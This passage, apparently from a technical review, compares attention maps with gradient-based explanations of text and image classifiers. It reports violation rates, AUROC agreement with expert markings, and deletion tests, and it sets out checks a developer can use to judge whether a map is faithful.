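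| Score | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | .31 | .28 | .40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | .16 | .18 | .27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | .15 | .07 | .25 |
| Attention × gradient | .02 | .03 | .06 |

In nearly a third of the Yelp reviews, the most strongly coloured word on an attention map was evidence against the prediction. Multiplying the attention weights by the gradient almost eliminated the problem. Using only the gradient's sign halved the error rate on Yelp, but the best results needed both its sign and its size, because the size also affects which word ranks first.

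The usual measures did not detect this fault. Liu and colleagues studied a transformer that answers questions about images and found nearly the same sufficiency scores in groups of cases with different violation rates. Words ranked second or lower mostly supported the prediction, so a test that removes or keeps many words at once can miss an error in the top-ranked word.

The text classifiers in this study were recurrent or convolutional networks with one attention layer, so the rates for BERT could differ. They may well be higher, because violations increased when Liu and colleagues added layers to classifiers for Yelp and SST, and the rate for attention multiplied by its gradient was 14 percentage points higher in transformers than in the simpler models. Integrated gradients also had violations, at rates of 4% in one model and 23% in another.

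### Newer comparisons

Attention multiplied by its gradient also did better than attention alone in tests from 2026. Chen and colleagues compared three maps of their news sentences with the experts' markings. The table gives the average AUROC under ordinary training.

| Classifier | [CLS] attention, last layer | Rollout | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | .523 | .497 | .583 |
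| BERT, larger | .554 | .515 | .621 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | .492 | .426 | .687 |
| RoBERTa, larger | .470 | .484 | .620 |

Attention alone performed close to chance for all four classifiers, much worse than in the tests of film reviews and hateful posts. The task was harder because biased wording is subtle and annotators marked fewer than two tokens per biased sentence on average. The results also varied widely between sentences.

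Chen and colleagues then added a training penalty for attention that differed from the experts' markings. Agreement with the markings rose for both versions of RoBERTa but fell for both versions of BERT, from .523 to .476 in the smaller BERT. Training attention to match such markings therefore does not reliably make the attention map more plausible on new texts.

They also masked the marked words and measured how much of the classifier's signal a small set of heads could restore. Classifiers with more plausible maps did not do consistently better on this test. But the test evaluates heads rather than word scores, so it cannot show which of the three maps is most faithful.

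Poolpol and colleagues compared attention with gradient methods in their image classifier. When they hid the highest-scoring parts of the scans, last-layer attention scored .407 (lower is better), compared with .512 for random hiding and .336 for the best gradient maps. Gradient maps have an advantage here because they explain one particular class. When the researchers averaged each gradient map over all classes, the scores rose to between .403 and .475, so attention did about as well as the best of them. This suggests that attention scores worse mainly because it has no information about the class, although the result may not carry over to text.

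*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its own method, which traces the output back through the model's components, with baselines that include last-layer attention, averaged attention and rollout. Its method was the most faithful on IMDb film reviews with the large language model Llama 3.1 8B. These results and the deletion tests in *Contrast-CAT* give little reason to choose plain attention when gradients are available.

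### Checks for a single classifier

Published rankings vary too much to settle how good a map is for a new classifier, but a developer can test it directly.

**Deletion against random words.** Removing half the words from a review will usually lower the classifier's confidence, whichever words they are. The useful quantity is therefore the difference between the map's comprehensiveness and that of random words. A comprehensiveness of .30 looks good until random words score .25. The check works as follows:

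1. Take at least 200 texts that played no part in choosing the map, including some that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Remove the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words and record the probability of the label originally predicted.
3. Remove the same number of random words, with ten different selections for each text.
4. Repeat the test with another kind of removal, such as blocking attention to the words instead of replacing them with [UNK].

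With 200 texts, each kind of removal takes about 11,000 runs, or roughly two to 13 minutes at 10 to 70 milliseconds per run. A map can beat random words just by ranking "superb" above "the", so a comparison with random content words is also useful. If the map does no better than random under one kind of removal, the replacement may be too crude, as with the black patches on the breast scans.

The violation test needs only one more run of the classifier per text. The developer removes the highest-scoring word and counts how often the predicted label becomes more probable. If the rate is near the 28% to 31% that Liu and colleagues found for text, the developer has good reason to stop presenting the coloured words as support for the prediction.

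Retraining a classifier with a different random seed shows whether its word scores depend on chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights were stable across seeds for some tasks and varied widely for others. A simple measure of stability is how many of the five highest-scoring words two classifiers share on the same text. In a text of 20 words, two sets of five chosen at random share 1.25 words on average.

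El Kacemi and colleagues show that the result of a single training run can mislead. They added a penalty intended to reduce stereotypes to LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts. With one seed, the penalty seemed to raise the classification F1 score by about .013, but over five seeds the average change was −.014. The penalty also worsened the sufficiency of the classifier's SHAP explanations in all five runs, even though accuracy hardly changed. A developer should therefore test the explanations again after changing the training, even if the classifier performs as well as before.

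If the maps differ between seeds, the classifiers may use different words, or the maps may be unreliable. Running the deletion test on each classifier with both its own map and the other's helps distinguish these cases, because a faithful map should work better on the classifier it came from. Stable maps can also be unfaithful, since a method that always highlighted the longest words would give the same map for every seed.

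If a gradient method gives the word with the most attention a negative score for the predicted label, the attention map is probably highlighting evidence against that label. The developer can check by removing the word and running the classifier again.

Perfect agreement between explanation methods is too much to expect. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below .5. Comparing only the top few words is more informative than correlating whole rankings.

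Averaged attention is better compared with gradient times input than with attention multiplied by its gradient, which agrees with attention partly because it is computed from the same weights. Where averaged attention and gradient times input disagree, the deletion test can show which better predicts the classifier's behaviour. The uniform-weights check described earlier shows whether the classifier's decision depends on the displayed weights at all.
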